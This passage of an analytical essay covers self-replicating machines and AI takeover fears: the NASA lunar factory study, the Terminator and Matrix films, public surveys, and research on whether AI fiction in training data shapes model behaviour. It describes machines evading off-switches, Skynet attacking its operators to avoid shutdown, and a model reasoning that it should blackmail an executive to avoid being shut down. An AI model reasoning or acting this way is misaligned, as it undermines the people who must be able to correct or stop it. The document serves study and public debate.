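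In both cases, closure above 90 percent took only 2 to 14 tons of soil. The last few percent accounted for nearly all the digging, so the team advised that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest. They called the imports "vitamin parts" because a factory needs them in small amounts and cannot make them. These would probably include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

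The report also gives a figure of 90 to 96 percent, but that comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves, so it does not measure the lunar factory. None of these percentages measures how hard the missing parts are to make. Computer chips weigh very little, so a factory could make 99.9 percent of its own parts by mass and still be unable to build a working copy because it can't make the chips.

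### How growth by doubling works

If a factory copies itself once a year and every copy does the same, the number of factories doubles every year. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024. Freitas and Gilbreath reach this number after 11 working years, because setup takes the first year. Their table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the long lunar nights. The 11 working years therefore take 22 calendar years from landing.

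The NASA study also gives a much faster schedule, in which all the factories cooperate on each new copy. This produces 12,367 factories in ten working years, compared with 512 by simple doubling. The study's forecast that output could reach a million tons a year within ten years depends on this schedule and on measuring time in working years.

Either kind of growth must eventually slow. About three billion seeds would cover the whole lunar surface. Crowding would start earlier, because a factory surrounded by others has no room for a copy next to it and must send materials past its neighbours to keep building.

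Suppose closure is 96 percent, so each 100-ton copy needs 4 tons of imports. Ten doublings create 1,023 new factories, which together need 4,092 tons of imports, about 41 times the mass of the original seed.

| Doublings | Factories | Imports for the latest doubling (tons) | Total imports (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 124 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,092 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 131,068 |
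| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 | 4,194,300 |

Growth stays exponential only if imports double every year along with the factories. Suppose suppliers can send at most 400 tons a year, enough for 100 copies. The number of factories still doubles every year for seven years, reaching 128. After that, it grows by only 100 a year, so there are 428 factories after ten years instead of 1,024, and 1,428 after 20 years instead of more than a million.

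### Who controls the missing parts

Whoever controls the missing parts therefore controls the growth, even if the machines do 96 percent of the work. This is a practical version of the locked safe in *R.U.R.* A supplier can stop the growth by withholding the parts, without having to defeat the machines or understand how they think.

However, the supplier has less power over existing factories, which would keep running until their imported parts wore out, and that might take years. Suppliers would also have to act together, because a single rival willing to sell could restore the growth. Current arguments about the supply chain for AI chips depend on similar points.

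Factory owners would have a strong reason to close the gap. The engineer Alex Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), assumed that landing a kilogram on the Moon would cost $2 million. At that price, the imports for the tenth doubling alone would cost about $4 trillion. Cheaper rockets would lower the bill, but it would still double every year. An owner would therefore pay a great deal for a machine that could make what the factories import, even without wanting to give up any control. If people want the gap as a safeguard, they will probably have to keep it open deliberately.

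Whether a factory can be kept from reproducing also depends on what it lacks. Freitas and Gilbreath discuss selling a "mule" factory, which manufactures goods but cannot copy itself because it lacks some vital software or process. They expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would let it reproduce, and doubted that any government or company could contain the technology for long. Their doubt is well founded for software, since one stolen copy can supply everyone, but a part that takes a huge factory to make is much harder to smuggle in the growing quantities that multiplying factories would need.

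### Could people switch it off?

The team's chapter also considers what such machines might do to humanity. The team had little time for this question and called its discussion a blueprint for further study. The discussion covers many of the worries that later writers raised about AI.

The NASA team thought that ordinary growth would be fairly easy to control. The instructions could include a counter that stops replication after a set number of generations. Operators on Earth could also send a signal to cut a lunar factory's main power line, because the factory would produce all its energy in one system, rather than in every cell as an animal does. The team worried more about smaller replicators, weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, since a large population might spread beyond anyone's ability to catch them. One remedy it suggested was predator machines that would dismantle the surplus,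 though people would have to control the predators as well.

They were less confident about the common reassurance that people can always pull the plug, partly for social reasons. They asked whether Americans could unplug all their computers, or the agency that pays their pensions. They wrote that reversing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people.

The other reason was technical, and the team turned it into a question. What is the simplest machine that could find a disabling device inside itself and get around it? They concluded that it would need at least four abilities:

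- forming new concepts;
- inspecting itself;
- writing its own programs;
- rebuilding or rewiring itself.

A machine that lacked any one of these four probably could not defeat its off-switch, but the team did not know whether a machine with all four could. Programs that write programs were rare in 1980 and are now routine, so that requirement offers little protection today.

Closure conflicts with control. A factory that repairs itself has to examine and replace its own components, which are two of the four abilities on the list. The better it can maintain itself, the harder it is to install something it cannot remove. The team drew a similar conclusion about built-in rules of conduct, such as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being. An intelligent machine able to reproduce and rewire itself could also alter its rules, so the team thought it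 nearly impossible to guarantee good behaviour. Its members hoped that people could teach machines right and wrong, and expected machines to keep to a moral standard more faithfully than people do.

Being able to remove a switch would not give the lunar factory a reason to resist, but the team did suggest how such a reason could arise without anyone intending it. If one factory began copying itself at the expense of its other work, and its copies inherited this change, they would soon outnumber the rest. Any inherited change that made a factory harder to shut down would spread in the same way. Copying the instructions accurately and limiting the number of generations would both reduce this risk.

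### Wesley's prediction and the four outcomes

The most pessimistic view in the chapter is quoted from a writer named Wesley, who argued in 1974 that machines are a form of life and evolve under the same laws as other life. Wesley wrote that machines had increased in total mass, variety, mobility and lifespan and were competing with carbon-based life, and concluded, "Machines will make carbon-based life extinct."

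This goes further than Butler, who expected machines to keep people as livestock. But the argument has the same gap as Butler's, since most of Wesley's trends came from people choosing to buy and build machines. Competition also requires something scarce that both sides need. Tractors don't compete with fish, but they did compete with horses for farm work, and farmers no longer had a use for most of the horses.

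Freitas and Gilbreath write that a freely replicating system on Earth could compete with people for living space and energy, and could smother them in its waste. On the Moon, it would have no established human population to compete with. Wesley's prediction therefore holds only if the machines are on Earth or seek what is on it, and if people cannot limit the machines' numbers.

The team called Wesley "unduly pessimistic" and said that the final outcome was unknown. It listed four possibilities:

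- people dominate the machines;
- the machines dominate people;
- the two coexist as separate species;
- they form a symbiosis, in which each depends on the other.

The team found symbiosis the most exciting possibility. People would live inside huge space habitats that built new ones as the population grew. Humanity would become part of a larger system, and no single disaster could destroy it. Another possibility was to send machines out alone as humanity's "offspring", a form of succession.

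The chapter does not give probabilities for the four outcomes or say what would lead to each. The outcomes also overlap. People living in a habitat that machines built and maintain are in a symbiosis only if the machines need something from them in return. Machines with complete closure need nothing from people, so the arrangement lasts only as long as the machines' goals or their owners' decisions support it. The team's favourite future is therefore safest when closure is incomplete.

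The chapter also presents the utopian hypothesis, predicting that machines would turn dirt and sunlight into almost any product, in nearly unlimited quantities, while heavy industry moved to the Moon and much of the Earth returned to wilderness. It also warns that the transition would be "excruciatingly painful" for workers and that abundance might make people complacent.

### How close later hardware has come

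The team proposed to develop the technology in four phases, which make a useful scale for later work:

| Phase | What the machine starts with | What it must make |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | A copy of itself, which then makes another copy |
| B | The same, with extra parts | Copies and useful products |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | All the parts as well, including those of its own tools |
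| D | Ore and soil | The metals and chemicals too |

NASA did not fund the plan. Freitas and Merkle attribute this to the new leadership after the change of president in 1981, and probably also to resistance within the agency. Frosch wrote in 1983 that he knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

In the late 1950s, researchers built small, simple mechanical devices that could copy themselves in surroundings specially prepared with the parts they needed. Industry also automated the assembly of robots. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open in November 1980, where robots would make other robots with only 100 supervisors. The plant would save a lot of labour, but it would not achieve closure because it would still rely on outside suppliers.

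The best-known step towards phase C is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts. It cannot print its metal rods, motors, sensors or electronics, and a person has to assemble the copy. Ellery regarded the motor as the key component because motors drive printers, drills, pumps, lathes and robot arms. His group tried several designs. One with plastic parts had too much friction because the printed layers were coarse. A metal version, driven by wires that contract when heated, turned only about once a second. The group then printed the steel core of a conventional motor, but had not yet included the plastic insulation between its layers, and a person still had to wind the wire and assemble the pieces.

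Electronics were even harder to make, since a modern chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 different physical and chemical processes. Ellery judged it totally infeasible to include one in a self-replicating system and considered older technologies such as vacuum tubes instead. Simpler electronics would let the system make more of its own parts but would reduce its computing power. The NASA seed needed a memory of 272 billion bits, and it is hard to see how that could be built from vacuum tubes. Ellery still concluded that self-replicating machines were within reach, which seems optimistic because the project had not yet printed a complete motor.

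More recently, *The Next Evolution* found that nobody had yet built the large self-reproducing machines that early writers imagined. No one appears to have done so by 2026 either, although some parts on Ellery's 2016 list may well have become printable since then. Advances in AI have helped most with information closure, because software can now plan and direct far more of a factory's work than it could in 1980. They have helped less with shrinking a chip plant or making a bearing out of lunar soil.

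## The Terminator and The Matrix: what the films claim and what they have changed

Far more people know self-sustaining machines from films than from engineering reports. *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) each began a long series, and both are about a war between people and machines that leaves the world in ruins. The machines in these films build more of themselves without help, which the NASA team could only plan. The films also give the machines a reason to turn on people and include a failed attempt to stop them, but the reasons and attempts are quite different in the two series.

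### Skynet and the plug

In *The Terminator*, the company Cyberdyne Systems builds Skynet, a computer network that runs America's nuclear defences. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the year 2029, explains that the military connected it to everything and trusted it to run it all. It then "got smart", saw all people, not just the enemy, as a threat, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. After the nuclear war, automated factories build the machines that hunt the survivors, and Skynet keeps some prisoners alive to work. The survivors win under their leader, John Connor, so Skynet sends a robot back to 1984 to kill his mother before he is born.

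*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds dates and a better motive. Bombers with Cyberdyne computers fly perfectly without crews, so Congress funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over all decisions about strategic defence. It learns faster and faster and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

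The second account is the stronger argument because it doesn't require Skynet to hate anyone. A system can't pursue any goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent that. This also explains why Skynet would attack while it still depended on people. A nuclear war would wreck the power stations, mines and chip plants that keep it running, and the films never explain how its factories would work without them. But a machine that expects to be switched off within minutes loses little by starting a war, even if its spare parts will run out in a few years. The robots in *R.U.R.* made a similar mistake about what they needed, though they had less reason to act as they did.

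The first of people's two attempts at prevention fails because they try to shut Skynet down 25 days after giving it control of the weapons. The NASA team had asked what abilities a machine would need to find a disabling device inside itself and get around it. Skynet doesn't need any of those abilities because it attacks the people who control the off-switch, so a switch works only if its operators are protected.

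The second attempt comes before Skynet exists. In *Terminator 2*, John Connor, his mother and a reprogrammed robot destroy Cyberdyne's research and a computer chip the company had salvaged from the first film's robot. The plan works and the film ends hopefully, but the sequels undo this success. In *Terminator 3* (2003), another military developer builds Skynet from Cyberdyne's patents. It now runs on thousands of ordinary servers and has no core to switch off. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), Skynet never appears, but somebody else builds Legion, an AI that does much the same thing.

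The studios had commercial reasons to bring the machines back, but the later sequels are also more realistic about prevention than *Terminator 2*. In that film, Cyberdyne's breakthrough depends on a single chip from the future, so destroying the chip and the notes could plausibly end it. Real AI research is spread across many companies and countries, and much of it is public, so destroying one laboratory would barely delay the others.

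### The machine state

*The Matrix* is vaguer about how its war began. Morpheus, a rebel leader, says that humanity created an artificial intelligence that "spawned an entire race of machines". He doesn't know which side struck first, only that people darkened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power. The machines now grow people in pods, live off their body heat and keep them quiet with a simulated world, the Matrix.

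"The Second Renaissance", a two-part short in the animated collection *The Animatrix* (2003), tells the history behind *The Matrix*. Robots do all the work, and people grow idle and vain. In 2090 a domestic robot named B1-66ER kills its owner, who was going to have it destroyed. It pleads self-defence at its trial and loses. Riots follow, and governments set out to destroy every robot. The surviving robots establish a country in the desert, Zero One, and prosper. Their factories outcompete human industry until most of the world's production is in Zero One and human stock markets crash.

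The machines ask to join the United Nations. The human governments refuse, impose a blockade and then bombard Zero One with nuclear weapons. The machines survive and start to win the war, so the human leaders cover the sky. When the last governments surrender, Zero One's ambassador signs the treaty and sets off a bomb that kills their representatives.

Skynet turns on people within moments of becoming aware, but Zero One spends decades trying to live alongside them. People have already lost their place in the economy before the war starts, and in principle the story could have ended with that displacement. The machines become hostile because of how people treat them, so the story is as much about politics as technology. It implies that people could negotiate with the machines, a remedy *The Terminator* doesn't offer.

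All three human countermeasures fail, and for related reasons:

- **The blockade** would work if Zero One needed imports. A supplier of missing parts can stop a factory from multiplying, as in the NASA design, but Zero One has complete closure. Its customers are the ones who depend on the trade.
- **The nuclear attack** relies on weapons whose fallout harms people more than machines. This is partly realistic, since many ordinary chips keep working after a dose of radiation that would kill a person. But blast, fire and the electromagnetic pulse would do enormous damage to a city full of electronics, so the film makes the machines too tough.
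- **The darkened sky** removes one of the machines' sources of energy and nearly all of humanity's food. Machines could switch to uranium or the heat of the Earth. Crops couldn't.

A measure against self-sustaining machines has to damage them more than it harms the people using it. This becomes harder as the machines produce more of what they need to keep running, which is a reason to act while they still depend on outside supplies.

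### People as batteries

The best-known premise of *The Matrix* is that machines could use people as a power source. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, all of which comes from food. Over a day, that adds up to 8.6 megajoules, or about 2,065 kilocalories, roughly what an adult eats. Morpheus says a body produces over 25,000 BTUs of heat (a BTU is about 1,055 joules) but doesn't say how long this takes. At 100 watts, it would take about three days.

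If the machines farmed all of the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive, the body heat would come to 0.82 terawatts, about 4 percent of the 19 terawatts that the world uses. The electricity yield would be much lower, because even the best possible engine working between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C could convert only 5.5 percent of that heat. This limit is the temperature difference divided by the body's absolute temperature, or 17 ÷ 310.

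| Quantity | Per person (watts) | 8.2 billion people (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the food | 100 | 0.82 |
| Body heat | 100 | 0.82 |
| Most electricity the heat could give | 5.5 | 0.045 |
| Electricity from burning the same food in a power station at 40 percent efficiency | 40 | 0.33 |

So machines that burned the food would get about seven times as much electricity, and they wouldn't need the pods. Cooling the room to 0°C would help a little by raising the theoretical limit to 12 percent, but the machines would then have to keep their prisoners from freezing.

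Food is a bigger problem than the conversion. With no sunlight, the machines would have to grow crops under lamps. If crops turn about 1 percent of the light into food energy, feeding one person takes 10 kilowatts of light, around 1,800 times the electricity the person could return. Morpheus says the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. A 70-kilogram body contains roughly 160,000 kilocalories in fat and protein, enough to feed one person for eleven weeks. A prisoner who lived 70 years would have to consume more than 300 others.

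Better engineering could not make human bodies a net source of energy, because a body can't give out more energy than it takes in. Morpheus also says that the machines combine body heat with "a form of fusion", which would make the people unnecessary.

In Neil Gaiman's story "Goliath", written for the website of The Matrix, the machines use human brains for computing rather than human bodies for power. This is harder to rule out, since a brain does a lot of computing on about 20 watts. But machines that can simulate a convincing world for billions of minds presumably already have enough computing power.

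The error matters because it makes the film too optimistic about human survival. Butler expected machines to keep humans as livestock because machines needed them for repairs and reproduction. The machines in *The Matrix* no longer need people for either, so the film explains why anyone is still alive by making the machines depend on people for electricity. Without this need, the machines might still keep people out of pity, curiosity or respect for an agreement.

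### Self-awareness and good stories

Skynet's awakening combines three claims that people often treat as one: a machine becomes conscious, it becomes hostile, and this happens suddenly.

A machine can displace people without being conscious, as George Eliot's machines do, and a program can act to avoid shutdown without feeling afraid. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a small real example. It reproduces the reasoning of AI models in an invented scenario where the model learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one case, the model had the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that it couldn't do so once it was off, and that it should therefore use the affair as leverage. This reasoning involves no hatred or sudden awakening, and treats survival as a means to an end, much as Skynet does in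 the second film.

The idea that an AI could suddenly become dangerous is harder to judge. Developers can give an AI new powers in a day, even if its abilities have grown over years. The disaster in *Terminator 2* happens mainly because Skynet has been given control of nuclear missiles. If it had become self-aware without them, its operators could have studied it instead of facing a nuclear war.

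In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias". People judge which futures are plausible partly from films and novels, so they are likely to overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. Bostrom pointed out that hardly anyone makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct with no warning and nothing to replace it. Such a film would be dull, but the event might be more likely than a war in which heroes fight off robots.

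Both series fit the description. The enemies have faces, they fight with guns at close range, and one special person can beat them. A machine trying to kill everyone would have little use for humanoid robots like the Terminator, because a pathogen of the kind the RAND team considered would kill far more people.

The bias is a reason to doubt the films' details, but not to conclude that machines are safe. Bostrom's example is a worse outcome than the one on screen. Knowing about the bias should also lead people to take boring futures more seriously, such as one in which committees gradually hand over decisions to machines for decades and nobody declares war. Screenwriters borrow from real worries, so a danger isn't less likely just because there is a film about it.

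### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, Cambridge researchers on AI narratives, looked for patterns behind such stories in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They found four hopes, each paired with a fear, with control separating the two. People hope for very long lives but fear becoming less human; they hope for freedom from work but fear becoming redundant; they hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that they will stop needing one another; and they hope for power over their enemies but fear that the machines will turn on them.

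*The Terminator* is an example of the last pair, since the United States builds Skynet to protect itself. "The Second Renaissance" begins with the second pair, as robots free people from work, and by *The Matrix* a machine supplies everyone with a false life. In each story, the apocalypse develops from a utopia that worked for a while.

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel to see how far the British public shared these hopes and fears, and weighted the answers to represent the country. Those who had heard of AI, 85 percent of the sample, read a short definition of it and then eight one-sentence claims in random order. They rated each claim from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and rated how likely it was. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned or unlikely, and 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

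| Claim about AI | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: machines replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
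| Alienation: we prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance: AI strengthens our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

The fear closest to the films, an AI uprising, was well known, and 30 percent thought it likely while 16 percent thought it unlikely. But people were slightly more worried about machines replacing them and about people preferring AI to human company. The wording may have affected this. The "uprising" sentence mentions computers becoming more powerful but doesn't mention them killing anyone. The "obsolescence" sentence covers relationships and social life as well as jobs, which Cave and colleagues acknowledge was an oversight.

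The survey provides little direct evidence that people got these ideas from the films. When 622 respondents explained in their own words what AI was, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned any fiction. Six of those named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.*, two named *The Terminator*, and nobody named *The Matrix*. Nobody had asked them about films, though, and people often forget where an idea came from. Richer and better-educated respondents were also more likely to have heard of an uprising (47 percent against 39 percent), even though it is the tabloids that tend to illustrate AI stories with the Terminator's metal skull.

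The most important figure for the prevention view may be that 61.8 percent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said that nobody would ask them, and others that the technology would advance whatever anyone did. Many older respondents blamed their age, and several people thought that companies, researchers or the government were in control. This sense of having no influence was unrelated to which of the eight stories people had heard, so it may not have come from films about unstoppable machines.

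### The "killer robots" experiment

A survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of films from other influences. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment on a narrower question, whether science fiction turns people against autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of scaremongering with pop culture.

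Young and Carpenter report on the politics site Good Authority that they showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular science fiction films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so the first group already had films in mind. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers.

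Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and more strongly still if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted fans. Few people mentioned fiction when explaining their opposition, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Carpenter had similarly argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that campaigners were channelling an existing concern, though she thought the phrase affected media coverage of the campaign.

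The result is good evidence against the idea that campaigners frighten people with a slogan, but weaker evidence about the films themselves, for three reasons. Nearly everybody in America already knew what a Terminator was, so one more reminder might add little to decades of exposure. A comparison between two groups of 500 can easily miss an effect of five percentage points. And the fans chose to watch all those films, so an existing worry about machines could have drawn them to the genre.

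### Whether the films help public debate

Critics object to Terminator imagery in the AI debate for several reasons. Ed Finn argued in the *New York Times* that stories about rogue machines are dangerous because they influence how people decide to run such systems. Young and Carpenter wrote their article in reply to him. Cave and colleagues worry that picturing AI as an armed robot draws attention away from problems such as biased algorithms. Exaggerated fear could also put people off useful systems, for example in medical diagnosis. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* also looks for ways to move beyond the prevailing stories.

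In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Beth Singler calls dystopia the "big problem" with AI in fiction and says the stories directly affect AI researchers and their work. Dihal adds that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a storytelling device.

The case for the films is that they let people discuss a danger before it exists. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) accepts that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but argues that fiction also lets the public reason about these scenarios. People can then dismiss fears that turn out to be unfounded and consider ones that sound absurd at first. The central warning of *Terminator 2* about delegated launch authority is sound, and the film has a larger audience than a policy paper on the subject will ever have.

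Whether a reference to the films helps probably depends on which part the speaker uses. One good argument from the films is that people shouldn't connect a machine to missiles until they know they can switch it off. The claim that the machine will become conscious and hate us is a bad argument, and it gives sceptics an easy way to dismiss everything else. I doubt that a picture of a metal skull adds much to an article about insurance software.

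### What the stories do to AI systems

The films may also influence how AI systems behave. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes film plots, fan discussions and essays on AI risk. Developers then teach it to behave as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. In a situation unlike anything in post-training, the model might do what an AI in a story would usually do.

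Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. "Misalignment" here means that a model acts against its developers' intentions or people's interests. Turner was worried about both fiction and blog posts predicting that powerful AI would have bad goals. He later told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

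Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option. The invented documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second. The third column repeats the first set after identical post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

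| Pretraining text | Covered scenarios | New scenarios | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Training on text about AI clearly changed how these models answered. But the extra documents about bad AI had a small effect, which didn't carry over to new scenarios, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, though, the rate of harmful choices stayed above the ordinary model's even after post-training, at 42 to 43 percent.

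The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The invented documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction, and the filter removed factual discussion of AI along with fictional AI villains. The models were also small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is very different from running a defence network.

Kutasov and colleagues worked with much more capable models. They concluded that Anthropic's earlier safety training had covered conversations but not situations where the model acts on its own, so Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. The Next Web left out the "most likely" in its headline, *Anthropic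 says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

As a remedy, they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the problem, since a remedy can work without removing the cause. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting misbehaviour across three such tests from 22 percent to about zero.

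*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, argues instead that post-training shapes a model's values far more than stories do, and will matter more as developers spend more computing power on it. Its main example is an Anthropic experiment in which a model cheated more after being trained on invented documents that described Claude as a cheat. Ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. The piece also says that one more story would be a tiny share of the text a model is trained on. The project has an interest in the question because it published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI destroys humanity.

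Tice and colleagues' results are partly evidence against this, since the benefit of good examples survived post-training. However, they used a simple form of post-training, without the long reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that many studies of humanlike misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

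Two other experiments suggest that the type of character matters. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a model that learned the goals of the good Terminator from the second film, then adopted the villain's goals when a prompt gave the year as 1984. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that AI assistants pick up traits even from human characters, and more readily from characters who resemble the assistants. If the same is true of fictional machines, Skynet may influence AI assistants less than HAL 9000, the polite and helpful computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

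Developers can deal with this without anyone having to stop making films about hostile machines. They can filter such material out of the training data, label it as bad behaviour or add better examples. In Tice and colleagues' tests, adding good examples worked much better than filtering and lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The examples had to be specific, though. Old novels rewritten to include good AIs, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn, worked far worse than short documents about what an AI should do in a dangerous situation.

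## Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and its critics

Bill Joy had long thought that intelligent robots belonged in science fiction. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the American computer company Sun Microsystems, and had designed software and microprocessors. In autumn 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil and heard him argue that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book that presented this future as a utopia. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the April issue of the magazine *Wired*, Joy explained why it alarmed him.

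### Why replication changes the danger

Joy compared twentieth-century weapons with three technologies of the twenty-first century: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded knowledge, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large, so governments ran most of them. Joy thought the newer technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could use them. He also warned that their products could copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once".

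Joy feared that someone would use genetic engineering to make a plague. In nanotechnology, he feared "assemblers", proposed molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. The engineer Eric Drexler had warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that artificial bacteria might outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days, a disaster called "gray goo". Joy also expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for an intelligent robot. He thought it was "only a small step" from there to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

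The argument is strongest for genetic engineering, because microbes already replicate. It is weakest for robots, because the step Joy calls small requires solving the problem of closure, which intelligence alone does not solve. Joy was half right that these technologies would not require large facilities. Companies train the most capable AI systems in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but a trained model is a file, and anyone who steals it can copy it.

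### Drifting into dependence

Joy was most troubled by a passage quoted in Kurzweil's book. He learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

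Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, people let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without anyone choosing to hand over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second case, a small elite keeps control and no longer needs anyone else's work. It might kill everybody else, reduce the birth rate until they die out, or keep them contented with hobbies, like domestic animals.

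The first case is an early description of gradual disempowerment. Its weak point is the step from dependence to loss of control. Airline passengers can't fly the plane, but they can tell whether it arrives safely and can choose another airline. People would lose control when they could no longer judge the machines' results or had no alternative to switch to. Kaczynski asserts that growing complexity will cause this, but doesn't show it. In the second case, the danger comes from other people, and the scenario resembles the dominance doctrine more than a takeover by machines.

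### Moravec's marsupials and Warwick's arms race

Joy found similar ideas in *Robot* (1999) by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America. After a land bridge formed to North America, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He adds that governments could tax the robots and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

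The natural history is more complicated than this. Fossils suggest that many of South America's large pouched predators died out before their northern rivals arrived, and opossums still live on both continents. The economic argument also has a gap, because people who own land or power stations get richer when robots bid up the price of land and energy. The higher prices would harm those who own nothing, or everyone if the owners could not defend their property.

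Moravec also described how machines might become self-sustaining by accident. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, extracts of which are in Elon University's database of predictions, he said he expected people to buy cleaning robots, then robots that learn, then ones that claim to be conscious, and then ones that are also highly intelligent. By 2040, he predicted, robots would do every job better than people. Companies would meanwhile set up robot factories in space from a small "seed colony", much as NASA's team had proposed. If a company went bankrupt, its unsupervised factory would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Competition among such machines would eventually spread towards Earth, and Moravec doubted that humanity would last long.

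He welcomed this. "I don't consider it a demise," he told *Wired*, because the robots would continue humanity as children continue their parents. He told Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, that turning into robots was "both inevitable and desirable". But unlike these robots, children don't usually make food too expensive for their parents, and someone who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to everything that follows. Joy replied in Chaudhry's article that people need not leave their moral choices to Darwinism. More recent advocates of succession have offered other reasons for welcoming it.

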